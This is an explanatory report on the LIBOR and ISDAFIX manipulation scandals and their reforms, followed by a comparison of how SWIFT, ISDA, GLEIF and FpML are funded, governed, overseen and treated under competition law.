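Barclays's swap traders stood to gain or lose from each day's rate, and they asked the bank's submitters for figures that suited them. The Financial Services Authority found at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. In March 2006 one trader asked for a very low three-month rate the following Monday, when his desk had about $80 billion of contracts due to reset. That Monday, the submitter wrote to one of the trader's colleagues, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% and 4.91%.

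A fall of 0.01 percentage points in the published rate was worth $2 million over three months on $80 billion. But the published rate was an average of eight banks' reports, so a change of that size in Barclays' report alone could move it by at most an eighth as much. The submitter's favour was therefore worth at most $250,000.

The regulator compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then reported. About 70% of the reports were consistent with the request, 14% were inconsistent and the rest were unclear. Some reports would have matched anyway, because rates rise and fall for ordinary reasons, so the messages are better evidence than the percentages. One submitter told investigators he had moved his figures by one or two hundredths of a percentage point to help the traders. Another thought he could justify his figures from market data, and a third denied taking the requests into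 account.

EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for euros, had a panel of at least 40 banks and dropped the top and bottom 15% of submissions. With 40 banks, that leaves 28 in the average, so each had much less influence than a bank on the dollar panel. One Barclays trader therefore recruited traders at other panel banks, later telling one of them that "the trick is you must not do this alone". He spent about two months preparing for a low rate on 19 March 2007, when the rate would set the value of many futures contracts.

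Barclays paid £59.5 million in June 2012, after a discount for settling early. Other firms' penalties were larger. The Financial Services Authority's *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR and EURIBOR* describes routine requests by traders at the Swiss bank from 2005 to 2010. UK fines for LIBOR and EURIBOR eventually exceeded £757 million, according to the FCA, which took over the Authority's work on markets. In the United States, the CFTC (2015) listed eight LIBOR penalties totalling about $2.7 billion, including two against brokers. The European Commission separately fined several banks for running a cartel. The Independent's *Banks fined record £1.4bn over rate rigging scandal* reports that Barclays and UBS escaped those fines because they informed on the others.

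### Low reports during the financial crisis

Anyone with a market data service could see the rate each named bank had reported that day. This should have discouraged false figures, but in the crisis it encouraged them, because a high rate suggested that other lenders thought the bank was unsafe. In September 2007 a Bloomberg article noted that Barclays had reported the highest three-month rates in three currencies and asked what was wrong at the bank. Senior managers were unhappy about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to report lower rates.

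On 29 November 2007, a Barclays submitter wanted to report 5.50% for one-month dollar LIBOR, when the bank was seeing market offers at 5.60%. His managers overruled him on a conference call because 5.50% would have been 0.2 percentage points above any other bank's submission, and Barclays reported 5.30%. A few days later, he or a colleague warned in an email that Barclays and the rest of the panel were contributing "patently false rates".

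Barclays's low reports probably had little direct effect on the published rate. Thomson Reuters excluded the four highest reports when calculating it, and Barclays's three-month dollar report was among those four, or tied with one of them, on 89% of occasions between September 2007 and the end of 2008. The greater danger was that the whole panel was, for the same reason, reporting rates that were too low. One Barclays submitter believed this was happening and estimated that the true cost of borrowing was 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points above the reported rates. At the top of that range, the error on a $10 billion position is $3.75 million over three months. His estimate is hard to test because lending for longer than overnight had almost stopped, leaving few real prices to compare it with.

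### Who checked the reports

In the spring of 2008 the press began to question LIBOR, and that June the BBA opened a consultation. Barclays's reply came from the manager who had been telling submitters to lower their figures, and it did not mention this. In August the BBA announced that all the panel banks were confident in their reports and that it would keep the existing process. Lehman Brothers failed the following month, and Barclays's managers again ordered lower reports. In 2009 the BBA required banks to have their procedures audited. Barclays agreed to this but changed nothing.

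Many people who gave evidence to Wheatley pointed out that the BBA lobbied for the banks it was supposed to oversee. Panel banks also had a large role in the committee that supervised the rate, and the committee's membership was not public. So the banks reported on themselves, gained or lost money from the result, and were overseen by their own association.

Self-reporting is less of a problem when somebody with an opposing interest can see the same facts. If a dealer records the wrong rate for a swap, its counterparty will object. Nobody outside a LIBOR bank had both the information and the motive to challenge its report, and the same problem arises when AI labs test their own models.

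The UK regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had some warning in April 2008, when a Barclays manager told it that you could say the bank was "guilty of being part of the pack" that understated its rates. The regulator did not start investigating until 2009, and it had no specific rules to enforce because reporting to LIBOR was not a regulated activity. Barclays's internal checks also failed. A senior manager raised the traders' conflict of interest in September 2007, but the compliance department decided that it did not need to separate the traders from the submitters.

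### The criminal cases

The Serious Fraud Office began investigating in 2012. ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports nine convictions and eleven acquittals. The best-known defendant, the former UBS and Citigroup trader Tom Hayes, was sentenced to 14 years, later reduced to 11. He admitted asking for figures that would help his trades, but argued that several figures could be honest answers on any given day and that he had only asked submitters to choose a helpful one. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a report influenced by trading advantage could not be a genuine answer.

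In *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this was wrong. A report was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion, which was for the jury to decide. The definition also allowed submitters to choose from a range of borrowing rates. The court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over EURIBOR.

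The court did not find Hayes innocent, and said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted him. IFR reports that prosecutors thought a retrial would not be in the public interest, so no jury is likely to settle the matter. The case also did not concern the banks' fines. Barclays, for example, was fined for breaking the regulator's rules on market conduct and internal controls, which set a different test from criminal fraud.

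On 7 October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more people, all former Barclays employees. The Criminal Cases Review Commission says in *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders' convictions are quashed* (2026) that it had found nothing to distinguish their cases from the first two. Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, formerly of Deutsche Bank, who had pleaded guilty (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). Eight of the nine people convicted have now had their convictions quashed.

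The judgment also exposes a weakness in the question that LIBOR submitters had to answer. If 4.90% and 4.91% are both honest answers, it is very hard to prove that a submitter who chose 4.90% to please a trader made a false report, unless he wrote down that he should be posting 4.91%. Since 2012, false or misleading statements in setting certain benchmarks have been a specific crime in UK law, but prosecutors still have to show that the statement was false or misleading.

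### The Wheatley reforms

Wheatley's final report, in September 2012, recommended repairing LIBOR and not replacing it. He thought that a quick switch could cause financial instability and set off lawsuits between holders of LIBOR contracts, and most of the market participants who responded wanted to keep some form of the rate. His main recommendations were:

- *A new administrator.* The BBA would hand LIBOR to another private organisation, which an independent committee would choose. A separate oversight committee would include users of the rate as well as panel banks.
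- *Regulation.* Both reporting to LIBOR and running it would become regulated activities.
- *Evidence.* Banks would support their reports with records of actual transactions, and outside auditors would check them.
- *Fewer rates.* The BBA would stop publishing LIBOR for currencies and loan periods with too few transactions to check the reports against.
- *Delayed publication.* Each bank's individual reports would stay private for three months, so that a high figure would no longer alarm the market and traders would find it harder to coordinate.

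The delay meant that outsiders could no longer question a suspicious figure the same day. Wheatley was relying on the new administrator to do that instead. He also wanted more banks on the panels, compelled to join if necessary, because a small group of volunteers was supplying a rate that the whole market used. The government accepted his recommendations in full, and a subsidiary of Intercontinental Exchange took over from the BBA as administrator in 2014.

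### ISDAFIX and the limits of transaction data

Evidence from transactions makes it harder to invent a number, but traders can also manipulate the transactions. ISDAFIX, a benchmark named after ISDA, was a daily measure of the fixed rate on a standard swap, such as the furniture maker's 4%. Firms used it to settle options on swaps. For the dollar version, a broker recorded the swap prices on its screen at 11:00 New York time and sent them to a panel of banks, which submitted their own figures.

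Traders had two ways to influence ISDAFIX. They could ask their bank's submitter for a figure that suited them, as with LIBOR, or they could trade just before 11:00 to move the prices on the screen. CFTC's *Examples of Barclays' USD ISDAFIX Misconduct* quotes recordings in which Barclays traders call the money they set aside for such trades "ammo". One day in 2007, Barclays was due to settle an option on a $635 million five-year swap and wanted a high rate. A swaps trader told the broker to hold prices up and said he could "burn" $400 million, though he needed only $200 million. An options trader asked the government bond desk to push bond prices down, which would raise the rate, and another told the submitter to report a higher figure.

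The CFTC fined Barclays $115 million over ISDAFIX in 2015. In 2018 it found that supervisors at BNP Paribas had taken part in the misconduct (CFTC, 2018), and three weeks later it fined Bank of America $30 million in its ninth ISDAFIX case (CFTC, 2018). It also fined the broker ICAP $50 million for helping several banks (CFTC, 2018). These settlements concerned attempted manipulation and false reporting, so they do not establish how far the traders moved the rate. They do show that a price taken at one moment of the day is a tempting target, even when it is based on real trades.

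### Rates based on transactions

There were hardly any trades on which to base LIBOR. Most contracts relied on the three-month and six-month rates, but banks had largely stopped lending to one another without collateral for such long periods. Stricter supervision could not fix this. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, announced that the regulator would no longer persuade or compel banks to report after 2021. LIBOR was phased out in 2023, by which time ISDA's protocol had moved many existing swaps to the replacement rates.

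The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is SOFR, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from overnight loans secured on US government bonds. For sterling it is SONIA, which the Bank of England calculates from unsecured overnight loans. Both use a whole day's transactions instead of estimates of what a bank could borrow at. SOFR covers more than $1 trillion of loans on a typical day, so a trader with $200 million to spend would have little effect on it.

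LIBOR was meant to include the risk that a bank might fail. The new rates, SOFR and SONIA, reflect little of that risk because they are based on overnight loans, which are much less risky than three-month loans. If a bank's own borrowing costs jump in a crisis, it can no longer count on its customers' rates rising with them.

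## Who paid for the finance standards and who controlled them

Many of the banks on LIBOR's panels also owned shares in SWIFT and belonged to ISDA, so cooperation between rivals does not by itself explain why LIBOR failed. The systems that lasted each needed funding, a way to make decisions and, in some cases, outside oversight, and they arranged these in very different ways.

| | Who pays | Who votes | Who watches |
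|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Users, partly by the message | Member institutions, with more votes for heavier users | Central banks, under a binding Belgian law from 2026 |
| Legal Entity Identifier | Companies that register a code | GLEIF's directors | A committee of more than 65 public authorities |
| ISDA | Member firms, through annual dues | Member firms, mainly dealers | No dedicated overseer |
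| FpML | Volunteers' employers, and ISDA | A standards committee of banks and software firms | No dedicated overseer |

### Charging for each message

SWIFT's revenue in 2024 was €1,114 million, according to its *Annual review 2024*. Message traffic brought in €473.7 million, other recurring charges €402.7 million, and the products that connect a bank's computers to the network €230.9 million. Staff were the largest expense, at €514.4 million for about 3,250 people.

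The network carried about 13.4 billion messages that year, so traffic revenue came to roughly 3.5 cents a message. The number of messages rose by 12.1% but traffic revenue by only 3.7%, so the average price fell by about 7%. A network can cut its price like this when most of its costs don't depend on traffic. A year later, Swift's *A year of shared progress* (2025) reported a record day of over 68 million messages, up from 59.5 million on the busiest day of 2024.

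Charging by use also determines how large and small members split a fixed cost. Suppose a network costs €100 million a year to run. Two large banks send 40 million messages each and twenty small banks send 1 million each, for a total of 100 million.

| | Equal shares | Charge by use |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank pays | €4.55 million (€0.11 a message) | €40 million (€1 a message) |
| Small bank pays | €4.55 million (€4.55 a message) | €1 million (€1 a message) |

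If the network's €100 million cost is split equally among two large banks and twenty small ones, each bank pays €4.55 million. If each message saves a bank €2 compared with Telex, a small bank that sends one million messages gains only €2 million, so it will leave. Once all twenty small banks have left, the two large banks must pay €50 million each. Charging by use keeps the small banks in at €1 million each, which reduces each large bank's bill to €40 million.

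A voluntary fund would be less reliable. Each small bank's fair share is 1% of the budget, so it could leave the others to pay and expect the network to run anyway. SWIFT prevents this free riding because it can refuse to carry messages for a bank that doesn't pay. Charging by use then makes the price acceptable to banks of very different sizes.

Charging €1 for a message that costs almost nothing extra to carry gives the largest users a reason to build private links between themselves. This may be partly why SWIFT earns less than half of its revenue from traffic and the rest from charges that depend less on volume.

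SWIFT's founders set it up as a non-profit cooperative, but it earns a surplus. Between 2020 and 2024, its net profit grew from €36 million to €133 million and its shareholders' equity from €487 million to €871 million. The 2024 cash flow statement shows no dividend. In effect, the members have paid more than the network cost and kept the difference as a reserve that they own together.

### Paying for things that anyone can copy

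The owner of a data format cannot charge by use, as the owner of a network can, because anyone who has the specification can use the format. ISDA licenses FpML free of charge. JP Morgan and PricewaterhouseCoopers paid for the first draft, and since then the main contribution has been the time of volunteers, whose employers pay their salaries. In 2002 ISDA asked members of its equity derivatives group for half a day a week. Ten such volunteers amount to one full-time employee, but nobody's budget for FpML includes that work.

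Firms can therefore use FpML without contributing to it, but these free riders do the contributors little harm. A bank that helps to write the format gains whenever another counterparty starts to use it, even if that counterparty never contributes. Maintenance is the weak point, because the volunteers' employers can move them to other work at any time.

ISDA relies largely on members' dues, which vary by class of membership. Primary members are mostly dealers, associate members are mostly law firms, technology companies and other suppliers, and subscriber members are firms that use derivatives without dealing in them. Non-members can sign the Master Agreement too, but ISDA reserves its netting opinions for members. This division is clever because the contract becomes more useful to everyone as more firms sign it, so ISDA benefits from letting it spread, while banks still have a reason to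 pay dues because they need the opinions to reduce their capital requirements.

The Legal Entity Identifier has yet another payer, the company being identified. Issuers collect a registration or renewal fee for each code and pass part of it to GLEIF. A company like the furniture maker pays every year for data that mostly helps the banks and regulators who look it up for free. This surely contributes to the large number of lapsed codes.

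### Votes that follow use

SWIFT ties votes to spending. An institution must hold shares in proportion to what it pays for network services, and SWIFT reallocates the shares at least every three years. Each paid share carries one vote and, according to SWIFT, has been worth €10,460 since 11 June 2026. A bank that sends more messages therefore has to put in more capital and gets more votes. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but changes to the by-laws or to the rules on who may use the network need 75%, so shareholders with just over a quarter of the votes can block them.

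Until 2026, countries' shareholdings determined how many directors they could propose for SWIFT's 25-member board. The six countries with the most shares could each propose two, the next ten could each propose one, and the remaining countries shared up to three seats. The directors worked for member institutions, and SWIFT paid only their travel costs.

The distribution of seats on the 2024 board followed traffic, which reflected the history of European and American banking. Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had two directors each. One of Belgium's directors came from Euroclear, which settles securities trades for much of the European market. China had one director, the same as Luxembourg, and India and all of Latin America had none.

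Basing votes on use assures the biggest payers that their money can't be spent against their wishes. But it also gives the institutions with the most to lose from a change the most power to stop it. Scott and Zachariadis noted in 2012 that SWIFT had created new membership categories in response to concerns that banks dominated it.

SWIFT has now replaced its 25-member board with a Supervisory Board of 15. Shareholders approved the new board in June 2026, to start work in October once regulators agreed, and Swift (2026) announced the members on 8 October. Eleven of the members listed in Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026) come from commercial banks, three of them American. The other four are the head of India's national payments company, a member of the executive board of Germany's central bank, and two experienced company directors from outside banking. According to Swift's *Supervisory Board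 Nominations*, independent directors will chair the audit, risk, technology and nominations committees. The plan also included a separate council to represent shareholders, because a board of 15 cannot give every region a seat.

GLEIF gives its users and regulators less say in board votes. Its directors are supposed to act for the system as a whole, not represent the companies that pay for codes. At least two members of the Regulatory Oversight Committee attend the board as non-voting observers, according to GLEIF's *ROC Observers*. The current two come from the Bank of England and Australia's securities regulator, and both work with the kind of data that the code is meant to improve. If they expect the board to make a bad decision, they can warn the committee, which has the formal powers to respond.

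ISDA, by contrast, began as a group of dealers that governed itself. Investment firms later won seats on its board, but dealers still hold most of them. Users of the contract who do not belong to ISDA, such as the furniture maker, have no vote. FpML's standards committee has had a more mixed membership from early on, because software companies have to build what the banks design.

### The committees that rule on defaults

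ISDA's Determinations Committees vote on whether a borrower has defaulted, and their rulings apply across the whole market for credit default swaps. In these contracts, one side pays a regular premium and the other pays compensation if a named company or country fails to honour its debts. Such a failure is called a credit event, and the contract's definitions list the kinds that count.

Before 2009 the two sides of each swap had to decide for themselves whether a default had occurred, so one pair of firms could treat an event as a default while another pair did not. That year ISDA changed the standard terms so that one committee's ruling would bind everyone who used them. Several regions each have their own committee. Each committee was originally designed to have 15 voting members, ten from dealers and five from investors, and ISDA itself does not vote.

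The committee needs 12 of its 15 votes, or 80%, to rule on whether a credit event has happened. The ten dealers therefore cannot decide a question alone, and any four members can block a ruling. If neither answer gets 12 votes, the question goes to three outside experts, who hear the arguments for each side. The majority's answer stands unless the experts overturn it, which takes two of the three after a close vote and all three after a clearer one.

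The committee's members trade credit default swaps themselves, so they may gain or lose money from their own rulings. LIBOR's submitters had the same conflict, but they reported something that outsiders could not see. The committee applies published definitions to mostly public facts, such as the terms of a bond or a missed payment, and its members' votes are public, so a biased ruling is much easier to spot than a biased LIBOR submission.

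Greece's debt restructuring in 2012 tested this. In February the European Central Bank exchanged its Greek bonds for new ones that would escape the losses planned for other investors, and Greece passed a law that let a large majority of bondholders bind the rest. Holders of credit default swaps asked whether these steps already counted as a credit event, and on 1 March the committee for Europe unanimously ruled that they did not. Critics objected that if losses of more than half did not count as a default, the swaps were worthless as insurance, and some suspected that the banks were protecting themselves.

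Eight days later Greece used the new law to force the losses on bondholders who had refused the deal. The committee ruled the same day, again unanimously, that a credit event had occurred. An auction on 19 March valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of protection owed 78.5%, or about $2.5 billion on roughly $3.2 billion of net contracts.

The two rulings are consistent because the definition depended on whether the losses bound all holders, and they did on 9 March but not on 1 March. As soon as the facts supported a ruling that would cost protection sellers money, the committee made it. But the case is a weaker test of the voting rules, because a unanimous committee needs neither the supermajority rule nor the outside experts. A split vote over an ambiguous clause would test both far more.

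A sound ruling also did not guarantee a sensible payout. Greece's debt exchange replaced most of the old bonds before the auction, and the payout was about right only because the new bonds happened to trade at a similarly low price. If the new bonds had traded near face value, swap buyers would have received very little even though the ruling went their way. ISDA rewrote the definitions in 2014 to address this problem.

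The committee is the finance body closest to a panel that rules on whether a threshold has been crossed. Its task is manageable largely because someone else has already set the threshold in writing and the contract determines the consequence without a second vote.

### Central banks and SWIFT

Because SWIFT only carries messages, central banks do not regulate it as a payment system. They began to oversee it together in 1998 because many of the payment systems they were responsible for had come to depend on it. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT is a Belgian company, and it works with the other central banks of the G10, a group of large Western economies and Japan.

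*Swift high-level expectations (HLE) coöperatieve supervisiegroep operationele risico's*, a Financial Forum article by Nikolaï Boeckx, the Belgian central bank's head of Swift oversight, describes how the central banks that oversee Swift divide the work. A technical group examines Swift's systems, a senior group sets strategy and makes decisions, and an executive group takes the conclusions to Swift's board and managers. A wider forum shares information with other central banks and discusses the Customer Security Programme. Swift's 2024 review still listed the central banks of Russia and China among the forum's members.

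The overseers assess SWIFT against five expectations covering risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. They can see board papers, security audits and incident reports. They do not certify SWIFT, which remains responsible for its own systems.

For more than 25 years, the central banks' oversight of SWIFT had no legal force. It rested on agreements with SWIFT and on persuasion, according to Van den Heuvel (2024) in *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, a bill in the Belgian parliament. Van den Heuvel argued that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some parts of the financial system, and cited rules that the European Central Bank had made binding on large payment systems in 2014 and a 2017 Belgian law on companies that process payments.

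According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, a parliamentary committee sought written advice from bodies including the central bank, the finance ministry, the banks' federation and a campaign group, and arranged a hearing with SWIFT. Parliament approved the law on 24 April 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026 with a transition until the end of June. It covers any provider in Belgium that handles more than a set number of transactions a year, and it lets the National Bank of Belgium enforce its requirements. Boeckx presents the change as modest. The overseers wanted to keep their existing methods and write some of them into law in case persuasion failed.

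The overseers have also influenced SWIFT's governance. According to SWIFT's 2024 review, the new board structure, with its independent members, reflects their expectations. One member of the Supervisory Board, Burkhard Balz, is responsible for payment systems at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank and one of SWIFT's overseers. He brings a public voice to the board, but the Bundesbank will now help to judge decisions he took part in. GLEIF avoids this problem by giving its regulators a seat without a vote.

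ISDA has no equivalent of either arrangement. Regulators supervise many of its members and have used that power to change how the market works, as when they ended LIBOR. The Financial Stability Board could ask ISDA for better fallback terms, but no public body approves the Master Agreement, reviews ISDA's budget or has a right to attend its board meetings. Courts check the text only when someone brings a dispute.

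### Whether public oversight made the systems succeed

Central banks began formal oversight of SWIFT after the network had been running for about two decades, and they did so because it had already become important. ISDA's contract and FpML also spread without a public overseer.

The rules that required companies to obtain an identifier did more for its adoption than the committee that oversaw GLEIF, although the identifier is the best case for the opposite view because public authorities designed the system from the start. The committee made this requirement acceptable by protecting companies that had to buy a code. Similarly, the Basel Committee's capital rules helped ISDA's contract to spread, although the Basel Committee did not oversee ISDA.

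Most of the financial world used LIBOR for decades while nobody outside the banks supervised it, so a standard can become dominant without oversight, and wide adoption does not make it trustworthy. LIBOR's panel banks could profit from false reports, whereas SWIFT's members have much less to gain from corrupting the network, since a garbled payment message harms the bank that sent it. This difference probably explains why SWIFT could work for so long with overseers who could only use persuasion, and why LIBOR needed outside supervision.

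## How competition law treated the finance consortia

Competition authorities had legal power over both ISDA and SWIFT from the start. No public body supervises ISDA, and until 2026 SWIFT's overseers could only use persuasion. Consortia are built on agreements between rivals, which judges and regulators view with suspicion.

### The rules on agreements between rivals

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Any contract restrains the people who sign it, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements outright as illegal *per se*, including price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up customers. Firms cannot defend themselves by showing that their price was fair, and the Justice Department can prosecute the people involved.

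Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, by weighing their effects. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff does, the firms must show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the firms could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement. A private plaintiff that wins collects three times its loss, plus legal fees.

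Ten dealers who agreed to charge a furniture maker the same fixed rate would commit a *per se* offence, but if they agreed only on what counts as a default, a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition.

The European Union has similar rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object, such as price fixing, or by their effect. A restrictive agreement is allowed if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Article 102 forbids dominant firms from abusing their position, and section 2 of the Sherman Act, on monopolies, is a similar rule in the United States.

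*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes guidelines in which the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that competitors sometimes have to collaborate to compete in modern markets. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but the court decisions behind them still apply.

### What courts expect of a standards body

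Two Supreme Court cases show how a firm can turn a safety standard against a rival. One is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society (ASME) published a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee for that part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking ASME about devices with a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

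ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The court still held it liable, because the men had used the authority ASME gave them and because the risk of paying damages gives an association a reason to supervise its committees.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the standard was an electrical code that many states and cities adopted as law. It allowed steel pipes for electrical wiring, and a maker of plastic pipes proposed to add its product. An expert panel approved the proposal, but it still needed a majority at the association's annual meeting. Steel companies signed up 230 new members, paid for them to attend and told them how to vote. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

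The jury found that the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules but had subverted its process. It put the plastic company's loss at $3.8 million, which the law tripled to $11.4 million. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of the steel pipes, argued that it had only been lobbying, because governments copied the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because people with a financial interest in the outcome had cast the votes. It added that safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested members from biasing the result. Courts therefore judge such standards under the rule of reason.

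Expelling a member is not always illegal either. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office supplies shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standards body should stay within Article 101 if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. FpML looks safe by this test because it has a mixed committee, open drafts and a free licence.

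### The engineers who argued from safety

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethical rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to cut corners, with potentially deadly results.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. The Court did not dispute that unsafe buildings are dangerous, but it held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

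The decision still allows an association to write safety standards, as the later *Allied Tube* ruling confirms. Engineers may agree on how strong a beam must be, but they may not agree to stop competing on price because competition might lead someone to build a weak beam. Dealers could likewise defend close-out netting as a way to make swaps safer to trade, but they could not justify an agreement to charge more by arguing that thin profits make banks fragile.

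### Two statutes that reduce the risk

Congress has made cooperation less risky without exempting it from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 extended a 1984 law on joint research to cover joint production, and the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended it to standards bodies.

| | 1993 Act | 2004 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Firms in a joint research, testing or production venture | The organisation that writes a voluntary standard |
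| What they must file with the Justice Department and the FTC | The parties' names and the venture's aims, within 90 days of signing | The organisation's name and the scope of its work, within 90 days of starting |
| What it leaves out | Swapping data on prices or costs that the venture does not need, and most agreements on marketing | The companies that take part, and any price fixing or division of markets |

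Under both Acts, courts must apply the rule of reason to the work covered, even if nobody has filed a notice. Filing limits a successful plaintiff to its actual loss instead of three times that amount. A defendant can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith. To qualify under the 2004 Act, a standards body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, a route of appeal and decisions by consensus. Neither Act stops the government from suing or a court from ordering a venture to change its conduct, and neither affects European law.

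The two older Supreme Court cases show the difference the 2004 Act makes. The Act covers interpreting a standard as well as writing one, so ASME would probably have owed Hydrolevel only its actual loss if the Act had existed in the 1970s and ASME had filed a notice. Allied Tube would still have owed triple damages, because it was a participant and not the standards body. The Act therefore partly protects an association from the consequences of its members' misconduct, but it does not protect the members.

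### La Poste against SWIFT

SWIFT first became involved with competition law as a complainant. In the 1970s Europe's state telephone companies, worried about losing Telex revenue, proposed to charge SWIFT by message volume. According to Scott and Zachariadis, SWIFT calculated that it would pay more than five times the flat rate overall, and about 22 times in Britain. It complained to the European Commission that the companies were abusing their dominance. The two sides then agreed on a new way to set the price, so the Commission never had to rule.

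Twenty years later, SWIFT was the dominant network. La Poste, the French post office, which also ran a banking business, applied to join in 1994. SWIFT consulted its French user group, which represented the institutions already on the network, and turned La Poste down because it was not a regular bank offering the full range of banking services. La Poste complained in 1996, and the Commission opened formal proceedings in March 1997.

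The Commission considered SWIFT a monopoly, since no other network connected banks worldwide. Refusing a bank access therefore amounted to shutting it out of the market for international transfers. The Commission also objected to SWIFT's "unjustified admissions criteria" and thought SWIFT had discriminated against La Poste in applying them.

SWIFT disputed this but gave an undertaking, which the Commission published in November 1997. SWIFT would admit any institution that met the criteria for joining domestic payment systems set by the European Monetary Institute, the forerunner of the European Central Bank. It would create a category of users without shares by its 1998 annual meeting, and until then would give qualifying institutions access through cooperation agreements. It would also tell the Commission if its board and a national group disagreed about an applicant.

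SWIFT had a legitimate reason to be selective, because one badly run member can endanger others, as the Bangladesh Bank theft later showed. The undertaking allowed for this by letting SWIFT insist on standards, set by a public body rather than by banks that might compete with the applicant. La Poste's complaint won access to the network but no say in running it, because users without shares had no vote.

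Lawyers often discuss such cases in terms of "essential facilities", things that competitors cannot do without. Van Siclen, in a background note for the OECD, warns that the term means different things in different countries and that even American commentators disagree about which cases it covers. The EU set its test a year after the undertaking, in a dispute over a newspaper delivery network. As Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter Q4 2025* summarises it, a dominant firm's refusal of access is abusive only if rivals cannot compete without the facility, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition in the related market, and the firm has no objective justification. La Poste would have had a good argument that it needed access, but would have found it harder to show that refusing one French institution eliminated all competition.

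### ISDA, Markit and the exchanges

ISDA's committees rule on credit default swaps, which trade mainly through dealers. A dealer quotes a price to buy and a higher price to sell, and keeps the difference, known as the bid-ask spread. On an exchange, investors can trade directly with one another, which tends to narrow the spread.

An exchange that wanted to offer these swaps needed to use the Final Price, the auction result (21.5% for Greece, for example) that fixes the payout after a default. It also needed the right to use the main indices of credit default swaps, iTraxx and CDX. ISDA claimed rights over the Final Price, and the data company Markit owned the indices. Deutsche Börse and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange both tried to enter the market between 2006 and 2009 (EuropaWire, 2013). The Chicago exchange planned to open a platform called CMDX with the investment firm Citadel in the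 autumn of 2008.

In July 2013 the European Commission sent formal charges to 13 banks, ISDA and Markit. According to the broadcaster DW, it suspected the banks of acting together to confine the exchanges to over-the-counter trading. In *Statement On CDS (Credit Default Swaps) Investigation*, Almunia (2013), then the competition commissioner, described ISDA and Markit as bodies that the banks controlled. His description matters because a firm acting alone may usually choose its customers, but competition law covers agreements between rivals to refuse to supply a newcomer.

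The Commission could not prove its case against the banks. In December 2015 it dropped the charges against all 13 for lack of evidence, according to TheWill's *EU regulators drop case against 13 banks*, and continued with ISDA and Markit. In July 2016 it accepted commitments from both, which made their promises legally binding without deciding whether they had broken the law. EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a trade chamber's copy of the Commission's announcement, gives the terms:

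- ISDA would license the Final Price, and Markit its indices, for exchange trading on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Neither would let dealers take part in licensing decisions or influence them.
- An arbitrator would settle disputes, and independent trustees would monitor both organisations.
- The commitments would last ten years, until about July 2026, and the Commission could fine either organisation up to 10% of its turnover for a breach.

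Markit's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission* proposes rules for the committees that advised on its indices. Dealers would keep their seats because they knew the market, but at least eleven of the 25 or more seats would go to investors, exchanges, trading platforms and clearing houses. Members could discuss which companies belonged in an index, but not licences, revenue or the merits of a new exchange. A Markit lawyer would attend every meeting, take minutes and make an audio recording, and the trustee would check the recordings for forbidden subjects.

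Investors had meanwhile sued in the United States, alleging that the defendants had conspired to boycott exchange trading and keep spreads wide. The case settled for $1,864,650,000. Judge Denise Cote of the federal court in Manhattan, who approved the settlement, called it remarkable in her opinion, *Value Recovery Fund LLC v. JPMorgan Chase & Co. et al* (2016). Investors' lawyers had obtained more than fifty million pages of documents from the defendants. Markit paid $45 million and ISDA $750,000, according to the magazine *CFO*, so the banks paid about $1.82 billion.

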